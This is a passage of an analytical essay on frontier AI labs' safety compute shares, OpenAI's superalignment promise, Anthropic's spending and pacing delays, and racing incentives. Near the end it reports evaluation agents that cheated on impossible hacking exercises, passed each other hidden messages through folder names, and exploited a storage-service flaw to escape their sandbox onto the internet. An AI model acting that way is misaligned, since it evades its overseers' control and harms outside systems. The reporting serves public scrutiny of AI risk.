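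Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to argue for its share of computing power. Another source thought the shortage had existed from the start. All of them spoke anonymously, and people whose team has just closed may well feel aggrieved, but Leike said much the same under his own name when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

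OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and described an approach with more testing of the models under development and less theory about future ones. OpenAI had promised the compute for work on AI that didn't exist yet, not for testing current models, though many researchers would defend the change.

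That summer, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would uphold the promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. He added in his letter that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not one team.

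The original announcement partly supports Kwon. OpenAI called the new team its main bet in basic research and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But the announcement dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, whereas "safety efforts" could include stopping today's chatbot from giving bad medical advice. Kwon's passage on compute also left out the figure the senators had asked for.

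The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI has not yet broken the promise in the most literal sense. It could still deliver most of the compute in the final months, but not to the team it announced, which lasted ten months.

### Closed teams and departures

OpenAI has since closed at least two more teams doing related work. In October 2024 it broke up AGI Readiness, which advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for AI as capable as people. Miles Brundage, who led that work, left at the same time because he wanted to publish more freely. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team that promoted the company's stated mission of benefiting all of humanity. The company described this as routine reorganisation and made the team's leader its "chief futurist".

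The public headcounts are rough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", estimated in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term AI risks there had left. He had already left himself, so he made the estimate from outside the company. OpenAI also hired during that period, and his estimate covers only one kind of safety work.

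Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February 2026. The two best-known departures that week had quite different causes. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned in his resignation letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't accuse Anthropic of a particular lapse.

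Zoë Hitzig, an economist who studied AI's social effects at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She objected because people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit this information. Within weeks, Anthropic announced that she was joining to connect its economic research to the training of its models.

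Critics often list such resignations together as proof that the labs neglect safety. Of the people named here, only Leike complained publicly about his budget. Hitzig's case isn't evidence about safety spending, though it fits conduct framing very well, since a company chose to sell advertisements and she could say who made that choice. Her move to Anthropic suggests that she didn't object to working at frontier labs in general.

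A count of safety staff also doesn't measure their influence. The Superalignment team had about 25 members but couldn't get chips. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) found that by the autumn of 2026 a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and its rivals was challenging executives and changing company policy. The labs can't easily replace them, and the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Employees told Curi they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Most of these people presumably wouldn't be counted as safety staff. Their influence has limits, though. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

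### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic published its 6% figure as one of three measurements meant to show the public how fast AI is developing inside the labs. The other two cover how much of the work AI does and how well people oversee it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the measurements as tools other companies could adopt. Including compute was sensible because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", a line quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

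Anthropic itself estimated how much of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026 went to safety research. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company left out any work that improved both a model's abilities and its safety. It also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the filters that check what users ask and what models answer. Anthropic therefore considers 6% a conservative estimate, and it calls the measurements prototypes.

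News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as the share of compute that went to safety when Anthropic counted only AI-driven research and development. If so, Anthropic's AI agents devoted twice as large a share of their compute to safety as the company did overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes the 12% as the share of all research and development compute used by AI-driven work. IT之家 explains the method more fully, so its reading is probably right.

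The 6% is a conservative estimate, but readers can compare it with the "substantial fraction" in Amodei's essays. In that week, Anthropic's chips spent nearly 16 hours on other research and development for every hour on work the company counted as purely safety research. Some will think that far too little for a company whose own alignment chief thinks AI could kill everyone. But Amodei was describing the company's whole effort, which includes people, classifiers and dual-purpose work, so the 6% doesn't prove him wrong.

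One week of figures also can't establish a trend or an average. Training a large model can occupy much of a lab's compute for weeks. The safety share falls during such a run, even if safety researchers keep all their chips, and rises again between runs. Anthropic chose the week, and readers can't tell whether it was typical. The company wrote that it expected the numbers to shift if the labs agreed to slow down, and said it would let outside evaluators monitor them.

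### Why the two percentages don't compare

| | OpenAI's 20% | Anthropic's 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of figure | A promise | An estimate of actual use |
| What counts as safety | Aligning superintelligence, as announced in 2023, or safety efforts across the company, as Kwon wrote in 2024 | Safety research, without dual-purpose work or classifiers |
| Share of what | Compute secured by July 2023, for any purpose | Compute used for AI research and development |
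| Period | Four years | One week |

The third row matters most because labs use a great deal of compute to answer customers' questions, and Anthropic's denominator leaves that out. To show the effect, consider the imaginary company that *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, describes. The company uses 64% of its compute to make its models more capable and 4% for other research, such as safety. It uses 19% to serve customers and 4% for safeguard classifiers, and most of the rest sits idle.

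This company could truthfully report three different figures for safety without changing how it uses its chips. It could say that safety research gets 4% of its total compute. Research of all kinds gets 68%, so it could also say that safety gets about 6% of its research compute. If it counted the classifiers as safety, it could report 8% of the total.

Growth shrinks OpenAI's figure in a different way. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute when it promises safety 20% of what it has secured to date. Even if it interprets the promise generously and gives safety 20 units in each of the four years, safety's share halves every year if total compute doubles every year.

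| Year | Total compute | Compute for safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 3 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 4 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |

A second lab might also have 800 units in the fourth year, use half of them for research and development, and give safety 6% of that half, or 24 units. The lab that reports 6% would then be giving safety more computing power than the lab that promised 20% and kept its word. These numbers are made up, but OpenAI's computing power has grown, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing power. It estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of a smaller total the year before.

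Critics who say that 6% is less than a third of what OpenAI promised are therefore making an arithmetical mistake. Six percent of a huge total may be more compute than the Superalignment team ever expected, but a defender of Anthropic who relied on this would also be mistaken, because the risk may have grown along with the total. If a lab trains models on eight times as much compute, keeping its safety research at the old size is hard to defend, and the share of compute used for safety at least shows whether that research is keeping up.

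### What a small share can hide

The labs reasonably object to all such percentages on the grounds that a good deal of safety work happens outside safety teams. Training a model to follow instructions accurately, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Kwon's letter relied on this point, and Anthropic implicitly acknowledged that such dual-purpose work exists by leaving it out of its count. A lab where everyone worries about safety might sensibly have no safety department.

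Once a lab has spread its safety researchers across product teams, outsiders can't see how much of their time still goes to safety, and the researchers may answer to managers with a launch date to meet. Companies can also easily stretch the labels "safety" and "capabilities". In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define capabilities work for a possible law and accept that the boundaries are fuzzy. They want a definition that still works when companies rename their projects to get around it, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that does advance capabilities. Two labs doing the same work could report very different safety shares if one followed that rule and the other counted all dual-purpose work as safety.

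Another reply is that safety research often needs good ideas more than chips. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave a team of AI agents a research problem about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, much the same subject as the Superalignment team's 2023 paper. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* measures success as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, a tiny expense for a company of Anthropic's size.

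However, the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Finding out what does work on those models presumably means experimenting on them, which takes far more compute. That fits what Kahn heard about the Superalignment team, which could publish a paper on a modest budget but couldn't pursue its larger plans. A small share of compute may mean that safety researchers need little, or that they have stopped asking for more. The best evidence of which is true would be a record of what they requested and what managers refused, and Kahn's sources supplied a rough one for OpenAI in 2023 and 2024.

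Headcount is also becoming a worse proxy for computing power. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with staff put in six hours for every hour an employee worked. Safety researchers can now direct large groups of agents, but only if they have plenty of compute. Oversight is mostly automated too. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of work by the company's agents each week for further checks and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to human reviewers. A lab could therefore truthfully say that its safety work had grown while its safety staff had not.

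Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention now limits how much the company can use its agents. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. If the same is true of safety research, a lab that adds chips without adding safety staff will produce results that nobody has time to check.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The critics' questions apply equally to labs that issue fewer warnings. Google DeepMind's group working on the safety of human-level AI wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% the previous year and by another 37% so far that year. Those rates are impressive, but they don't show how large the group was.

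Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products, where it said they would continue to support responsible development. Kwon made the same argument about OpenAI, and it is just as hard for outsiders to check. The Washington Post reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the company, that the safety team at xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, had only two or three people for most of 2025. If that is accurate, xAI had about a tenth as many people on safety as OpenAI had on Superalignment alone when OpenAI closed that team.

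Comparing compute is harder for companies that also run other businesses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says its researchers aren't sure how much of Google DeepMind's compute supports frontier AI and how much supports Google's ordinary business. Google could make its safety share look large or tiny by choosing which compute to count in the total, and defend either choice.

### What the labs would have to publish

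Comparing labs fairly requires them to define safety spending and total spending the same way. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research and development, to safety research and to serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland's main aim is to let governments or the labs themselves enforce a slowdown, but the reports would also show whether a lab's spending matched its warnings.

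The method starts with records that a company could keep of every job its chips run. Each record would list the chip hours, the chip type, who ran the job, and which model and data it used. The company would then sort the jobs into categories, adjust for differences in chip speed, and publish the totals. On their proposal's website, Dean and Larsen warn that a company under pressure would have many ways to cheat. They think extra checks could hold the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of a company's compute, that error is small enough to confirm that capabilities research has fallen from 66% to 20%, as in their example, but too large to check a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

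Auditors could do better on a narrower question, which is whether the computing jobs a company labels as safety deserve the label. They could ignore its other jobs, because a company has little reason to hide safety research and would mostly be tempted to exaggerate it. Dual-purpose work should be listed separately, so that readers can include it or not. The figures should cover a full quarter or year and give amounts as well as percentages, so that readers can see whether safety work is growing and whether it is still a small part of the total. The company should also report how many employees work mainly on safety, how many it has in total, and any team it has closed or merged.

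Some of this would take months to set up. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) argues that the labs could start immediately by publishing the amount of compute they used to train each model, a number they already have. That number wouldn't reveal anything about safety by itself, but outsiders could compare the compute spent on safety against it. Anthropic could publish yearly figures in its annual public benefit report. In the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith".

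OpenAI could settle the argument about its promise by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used for work on aligning superintelligence. The four years end in July 2027.

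## Can a company warn about dangerous AI while racing to build it?

Labs order the compute they divide between safety and other research, often years in advance. So when a chief executive warns that much more powerful AI will arrive within a year or two, he is partly describing what his company expects to get for its money. In his resignation post, Coxon repeated the usual response to such warnings: "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?"

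On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders complained that the company warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicised their statement. The center had also organised the extinction warning that Amodei signed in 2023.

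A company can honestly do both, because someone who thinks dangerous AI is coming anyway may want careful people to build it. But this defence depends on how much of the pressure to race comes from the company's own decisions, and on what the company gives up to reduce that pressure.

### Bills that run to 2045

More is known about Anthropic's compute than about most labs' because it had to describe its finances to potential shareholders. On November 10 it reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

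Reports on the original prospectus of October 26 give smaller totals because they count different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Sebastian Herrera and Kahn, 2026) found at least $475 billion in cloud computing commitments, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company also intends to set up its own data centres.

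Anthropic owes much of this money even if it doesn't use the chips. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, due as they deliver the capacity. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX's AI division. Google and SpaceX train their own frontier models, so Anthropic is paying two of its rivals.

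Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than it has. Most of them pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. If a rival releases a better model, Anthropic's revenue may fall while its bills stay the same, which gives managers a reason to release the next model quickly. Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

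EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, about $17 billion of it from the third quarter. A full year at the third-quarter rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due, which doesn't include payroll.

But Anthropic is not desperate. Its revenue has been growing very fast, and Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it has $131 billion on hand. Amodei said in December 2025 that he plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what he expects, so that the company can pay its bills even if demand is weak. He also said that a lab that orders too little compute loses customers to competitors. He knew the risks of ordering too much and too little when he signed the contracts, so any pressure the contracts now put on Anthropic to release models is partly his own doing.

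Anthropic spends most of its computing money on developing future models. Herrera and Kahn report that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. If safety research received 6% of that research and development compute, as it did in Anthropic's sample week in July, its share was worth roughly $580 million over the six months.

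According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also found that the company barely mentions existential risk there and plays down the danger. Amodei distinguishes AI that helps human researchers from AI that builds its successors without human understanding, and he opposes only the second. But he has told the public that using AI to build better AI could outrun human control, and his company has told investors that its business depends on doing so.

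The other labs' plans are on a similar scale, though the figures aren't strictly comparable. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. At the start of 2026, Google's parent Alphabet planned to invest $175 billion to $185 billion that year, about twice as much as in 2025, and Meta planned $115 billion to $135 billion. Alphabet's and Meta's figures include equipment for ordinary products such as web search and social media.

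### What the neighbours pay

People who live near data centres bear some of the burden. They mostly complain about electricity bills, water and air pollution, none of which depends on whether superintelligence ever arrives.

Electricity is the most widespread complaint because even customers far from any data centre can pay more. On PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states in the eastern United States, utilities pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The grid's independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of those payments for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres, and utilities pass such costs on to households. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause. The promise is useful, but applying it requires working out how much of a regional price rise one company caused.

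Data centres' water use is more a local problem than a national one. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres in the United States directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023. The estimate covers all data centres, including those that store photographs and process payments. That is a small part of the country's water use, but a large data centre can strain the supply of a dry town.

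The best-known dispute over air pollution is in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its Colossus data centre in 2024. Campaigners accused the company of running up to 35 gas turbines without permits, near neighbourhoods that already had polluted air. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit. In July 2025 the county approved a permit for 15 of them.

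These are clear examples of conduct, because a company chose the site, the power source and the date. They also give people with different fears a reason to oppose the same building. A resident who worries about her electricity bill and a researcher who worries about extinction may both want the company to build it later, or not at all.

### Two labs and a test

The labs' main defence is that they are in a race to the bottom, where any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Their employees accept this too. *Pacing the Frontier*, an employees' letter from July 2026 that now has 1,386 signatures, describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

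Two labs, Alpha and Beta, compete for $10 billion of sales. Each has a new model and can either spend $1 billion and three months testing it, or skip the test. If they both test or both skip, they split the sales equally. If only one skips, it gets to market first and takes $7 billion, leaving $3 billion for the other.

But each untested model brings a 10% chance of an accident that would cost each lab $10 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, so every skipped test costs each lab $1 billion on average. The table gives their expected profits, with Alpha's first.

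| | Beta tests | Beta skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha tests | $4 billion, $4 billion | $1 billion, $6 billion |
| Alpha skips | $6 billion, $1 billion | $3 billion, $3 billion |

If Beta tests, Alpha makes $4 billion by testing and $6 billion by skipping. If Beta skips, Alpha makes $1 billion by testing and $3 billion by skipping. Alpha therefore makes $2 billion more by skipping, whatever Beta does, and Beta is in the same position. So both skip, and each makes $3 billion instead of the $4 billion it would have made if both had tested.

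The table leaves out the effects on everyone outside the labs. If an accident would also do $100 billion of damage to the public, each skipped test costs the public $10 billion on average. The labs don't pay that cost, so it doesn't affect their choice.

The example does give a lab a partial excuse. If Alpha tests and Beta doesn't, Alpha gives up $2 billion and the public still faces half the danger. A company can't do that indefinitely, and if it goes bankrupt, only the careless lab remains. But Alpha's testing would still spare the public an average loss of $10 billion.

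Alpha also can't excuse skipping precautions by saying that Beta forced it to, because Alpha puts pressure on Beta too. When Alpha skips precautions, a careful Beta's profit falls from $4 billion to $1 billion. Each company's chief executive can truthfully complain about competitive pressure from the other, but both companies contribute to that pressure.

The labs could also support a rule that fines any lab more than $2 billion for skipping the test. Testing would then be the better choice for each lab, whatever the other did. Both would test, neither would pay the fine, and each would make $1 billion more than before. A company that sincerely says it is trapped should therefore want a fine that large.

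Real labs can also watch each other and make conditional offers, such as promising to test for as long as a rival does. Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law is presumably the main obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce or when.

Competition for profit can't by itself explain why an executive who takes the danger of extinction seriously would race. In the example, skipping tests pays only because an accident would cost the labs fairly little. If it would cost each of them more than $30 billion, each would do better to test, even if the other skipped. In an accident that killed everyone, they would lose everything. To race despite that danger, an executive would also have to believe that his own racing adds little to it, or that his rivals would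 do something worse if he stopped. Amodei has argued both, but either belief is convenient for someone who runs a lab.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

On October 19, 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, posted a list of nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. He was unhappy with its response to criticism of a draft AI bill the company had circulated in Congress. Two days later Amodei replied at length on X, defending Anthropic's record item by item. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the exchange, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced Calvin's list.

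Four of Calvin's items were about speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips and made deals for $500 billion in compute. Claude now led 26% of the company's AI development tasks, and Anthropic was using huge amounts of compute to speed up AI research.

The rest were about rules and public statements. Calvin objected to two changes to Anthropic's safety frameworks and to a letter it sent to Congress about hacking incidents. The company later retracted part of the letter. He also listed the draft bill and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

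Outsiders can check most of this. A week after Calvin's post, Anthropic confirmed the rough size of the compute deals in its prospectus, where false statements can lead to lawsuits. The 26% comes from Anthropic's own measurements. Anyone can read the frameworks and the bill. But nobody has shown how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of Anthropic's chip team or compute deals, so the harm to the public is unknown.

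Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better, and took responsibility. He defended the framework changes as necessary flexibility. He said the four items about speed were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown.

That last answer is accurate but doesn't address Calvin's point. Buying chips and automating research are ordinary business for a frontier lab, and critics of the race object to that business. The deals came first, but that doesn't help much either, since Anthropic will be paying for compute into the 2040s.

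Amodei then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He thinks they far outweigh Calvin's list. The table separates what outsiders can check from what they have to take on trust.

| Amodei's item | What outsiders can check | What they can't easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Support for SB 53, California's AI safety law | Anthropic's public position | How much political goodwill it lost |
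| Strict filters against biological weapons | Requests that the models refuse | Sales lost to less strict rivals |
| Holding back Mythos-class models | The general release in June | The state of the models in February, and the lead lost |
| An essay on AI policy | The text | Whether it cost anything |
| A clash with the US Department of War | The government's own statements and contracts | Business lost elsewhere |
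| Support for export controls on chips | Anthropic's public position | Whether it loses more than it gains from weaker Chinese rivals |
| Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | The published policy | Revenue given up |
| Long risk reports and system cards | The documents | Customers put off by them |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | The number of shares and their price | How much good the money will do |

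The cost of the stock gift is the easiest to verify, because anyone can multiply the number of shares by their price. What Anthropic lost in the clash with the Department of War is the next easiest, because the department has its own records and no reason to flatter Anthropic. In most of the other cases, outsiders can confirm what Anthropic did but not what it lost.

The items are also poor answers to the complaint about speed, because a company can give away stock, publish long reports and refuse Chinese customers while building as fast as it can. The closest to a good answer is Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. Constantin reports that Anthropic had the first of these models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Before June, Anthropic gave access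 only to a few partners who defend computer systems against such attacks.

This was real restraint, of a kind Amodei had not discussed when he explained the release of Claude Opus 4. He wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is plausible, because by October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, and four months is a long time when rivals are so close.

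The cost of holding back models is hard to see in Anthropic's revenue, though. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, although its strongest models were not on general sale for most of that period. Revenue might have grown even faster if they had been. Keeping a model from customers also doesn't stop a lab from using it for its own research, so a delayed release can reduce the danger from hackers without slowing the race.

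Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's decisions involved sacrifices and doesn't think they were schemes, but he believes other considerations forced several of them, in ways the public couldn't see. He concludes that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires. That seems right, and it explains how both lists can be accurate. Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for caution, and Calvin's that it is also making much larger ones for speed.

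### The race to the top

Amodei told Calvin that much of what Calvin disliked followed from Anthropic's basic strategy, the race to the top. Amodei says this means showing that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes other labs to adopt them. He insists that it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

He gives recruitment as an example. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have mentioned it.

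The strategy assumes that the payoffs in the race can change without a government fine. If a reputation for care moved more than $2 billion of profit from a careless lab to a careful one, Alpha and Beta would each do better to test. Such a reputation could attract researchers with rare skills, who may well be worth that much. But this incentive works only for practices that job candidates can see and care about, and it is weakest where caution costs most. Publishing a better safety report to please a candidate costs a rival far less than holding back a model for four months.

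Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but sees a flaw in it. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic know they have to fit its culture, so they may praise the practice whether or not it influenced them. Other labs may then get a false impression of how much the practice matters.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of his company's pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. He suggested that labs agree on common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan noted that labs rarely share such data and that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

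OpenAI's openness led Anthropic to match it within weeks. Because Anthropic was the one following, this is no evidence that Anthropic has to lead the field to influence the field. A company also gives up much less by publishing a curve than by obeying a limit based on it.

Whether Anthropic needs to lead matters a great deal, because a leading lab also makes its rivals hurry. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running both a race to superintelligence and a "race to the top" on safety practices, and that it draws its rivals into both. If even the best safety practices are still inadequate, as he thinks, this does more harm than good. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. That concession is hard to reconcile with the comment about second place that appears on Calvin's list.

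Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, raises a different objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong as So8res (2026). He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater responsibility, to do everything possible "to *change the circumstances*".

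Soares thinks Anthropic fails by that standard. He describes a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei talked about Coxon instead and insisted that Coxon's main concern wasn't Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. A leader who wants governments to change the rules has to convince them that the danger is serious, and an evasive answer on television wastes a chance to do that.

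Soares's standard is demanding, since no company does everything possible about anything. A fairer test is whether Anthropic argues for rules that would bind it as well as its rivals. It had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and 11 days after Soares's post Amodei called for a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs. But Soares's principle follows from the labs' own defence, because if competition makes a careful company race, then changing the terms of competition is the most important safety work that company can do.

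CA23's LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) tries to infer that strategy from the company's behaviour. CA23 thinks Anthropic will race to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead to research how to make AI safe. After that, it would go on to build superintelligence and gamble on one decisive act to make the world secure.

CA23 grants that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But it objects that Anthropic's plan requires a lead over its competitors, and that, judging by its current position, the company will have a lead of less than a month. Amodei himself thinks researchers could use an extra year or two. If CA23 is right about the strategy, Anthropic is accepting the danger of a race to gain a period of safety research that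 would be too short to be of much use.

Amodei would reject that description, since he denies rushing to build the technology first. CA23 would presumably answer that Anthropic's spending is better evidence than its essays. But the day after CA23's post, the company announced that it had delayed its next model.

### Six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay is evidence against that conclusion because Anthropic acted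 alone.

Anthropic's six-week delay will probably change very little. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that it puts back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and not its research. Its staff and their AI agents can spend the six weeks improving the methods for the next model, so a run that starts in January will probably be better than the one they would have started in November.

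The 14-day wait would have a greater effect if Anthropic continued it. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and two groups have estimated the effects of both versions.

| Measure | Estimated delay, according to Lifland | Estimated delay to superintelligence, according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks later | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
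| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to AI that fully automates AI research, 4 weeks to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days in Lifland's estimate) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the gains are modest because a lab waiting to use its newest model carries on with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't add the extra year or two he hopes for. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

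In September the mathematician Olle Häggström compared the labs to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Lifland was kinder and thought the waiting period useful partly as practice, but he would still prefer a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

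The delay also seems to have cost Anthropic little. Its computing obligations for the year average about $1.4 billion a week whether or not it is training a new model, but it can use the chips for other research or for customers. Its share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, and one morning is a very short period to judge by, but a step that pleases investors is weak evidence that the company sacrificed anything. The episode also weakens the labs' usual excuse, because Anthropic slowed down a little on its own during the race and its share price did not fall that morning.

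## When an AI system causes harm, is the fault in the model or the company?

Estimates of what a six-week delay achieves concern possible future dangers. But between January and July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in testing them. Both companies investigated and published their findings, so readers can compare what happened with each framing of the risk, as a result of the technology's power or of the company's conduct.

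### The attack on Hugging Face

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can find and exploit security flaws. One of its tests is ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a target program and retrieve a secret string. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran these exercises in sandboxes, without the filters that stop its released models from hacking, to measure the tested models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI ran inside its own network.

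On July 8 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the exercises. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had unintentionally made some of the exercises impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving each other messages in the names of Artifactory folders. Some then used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet.

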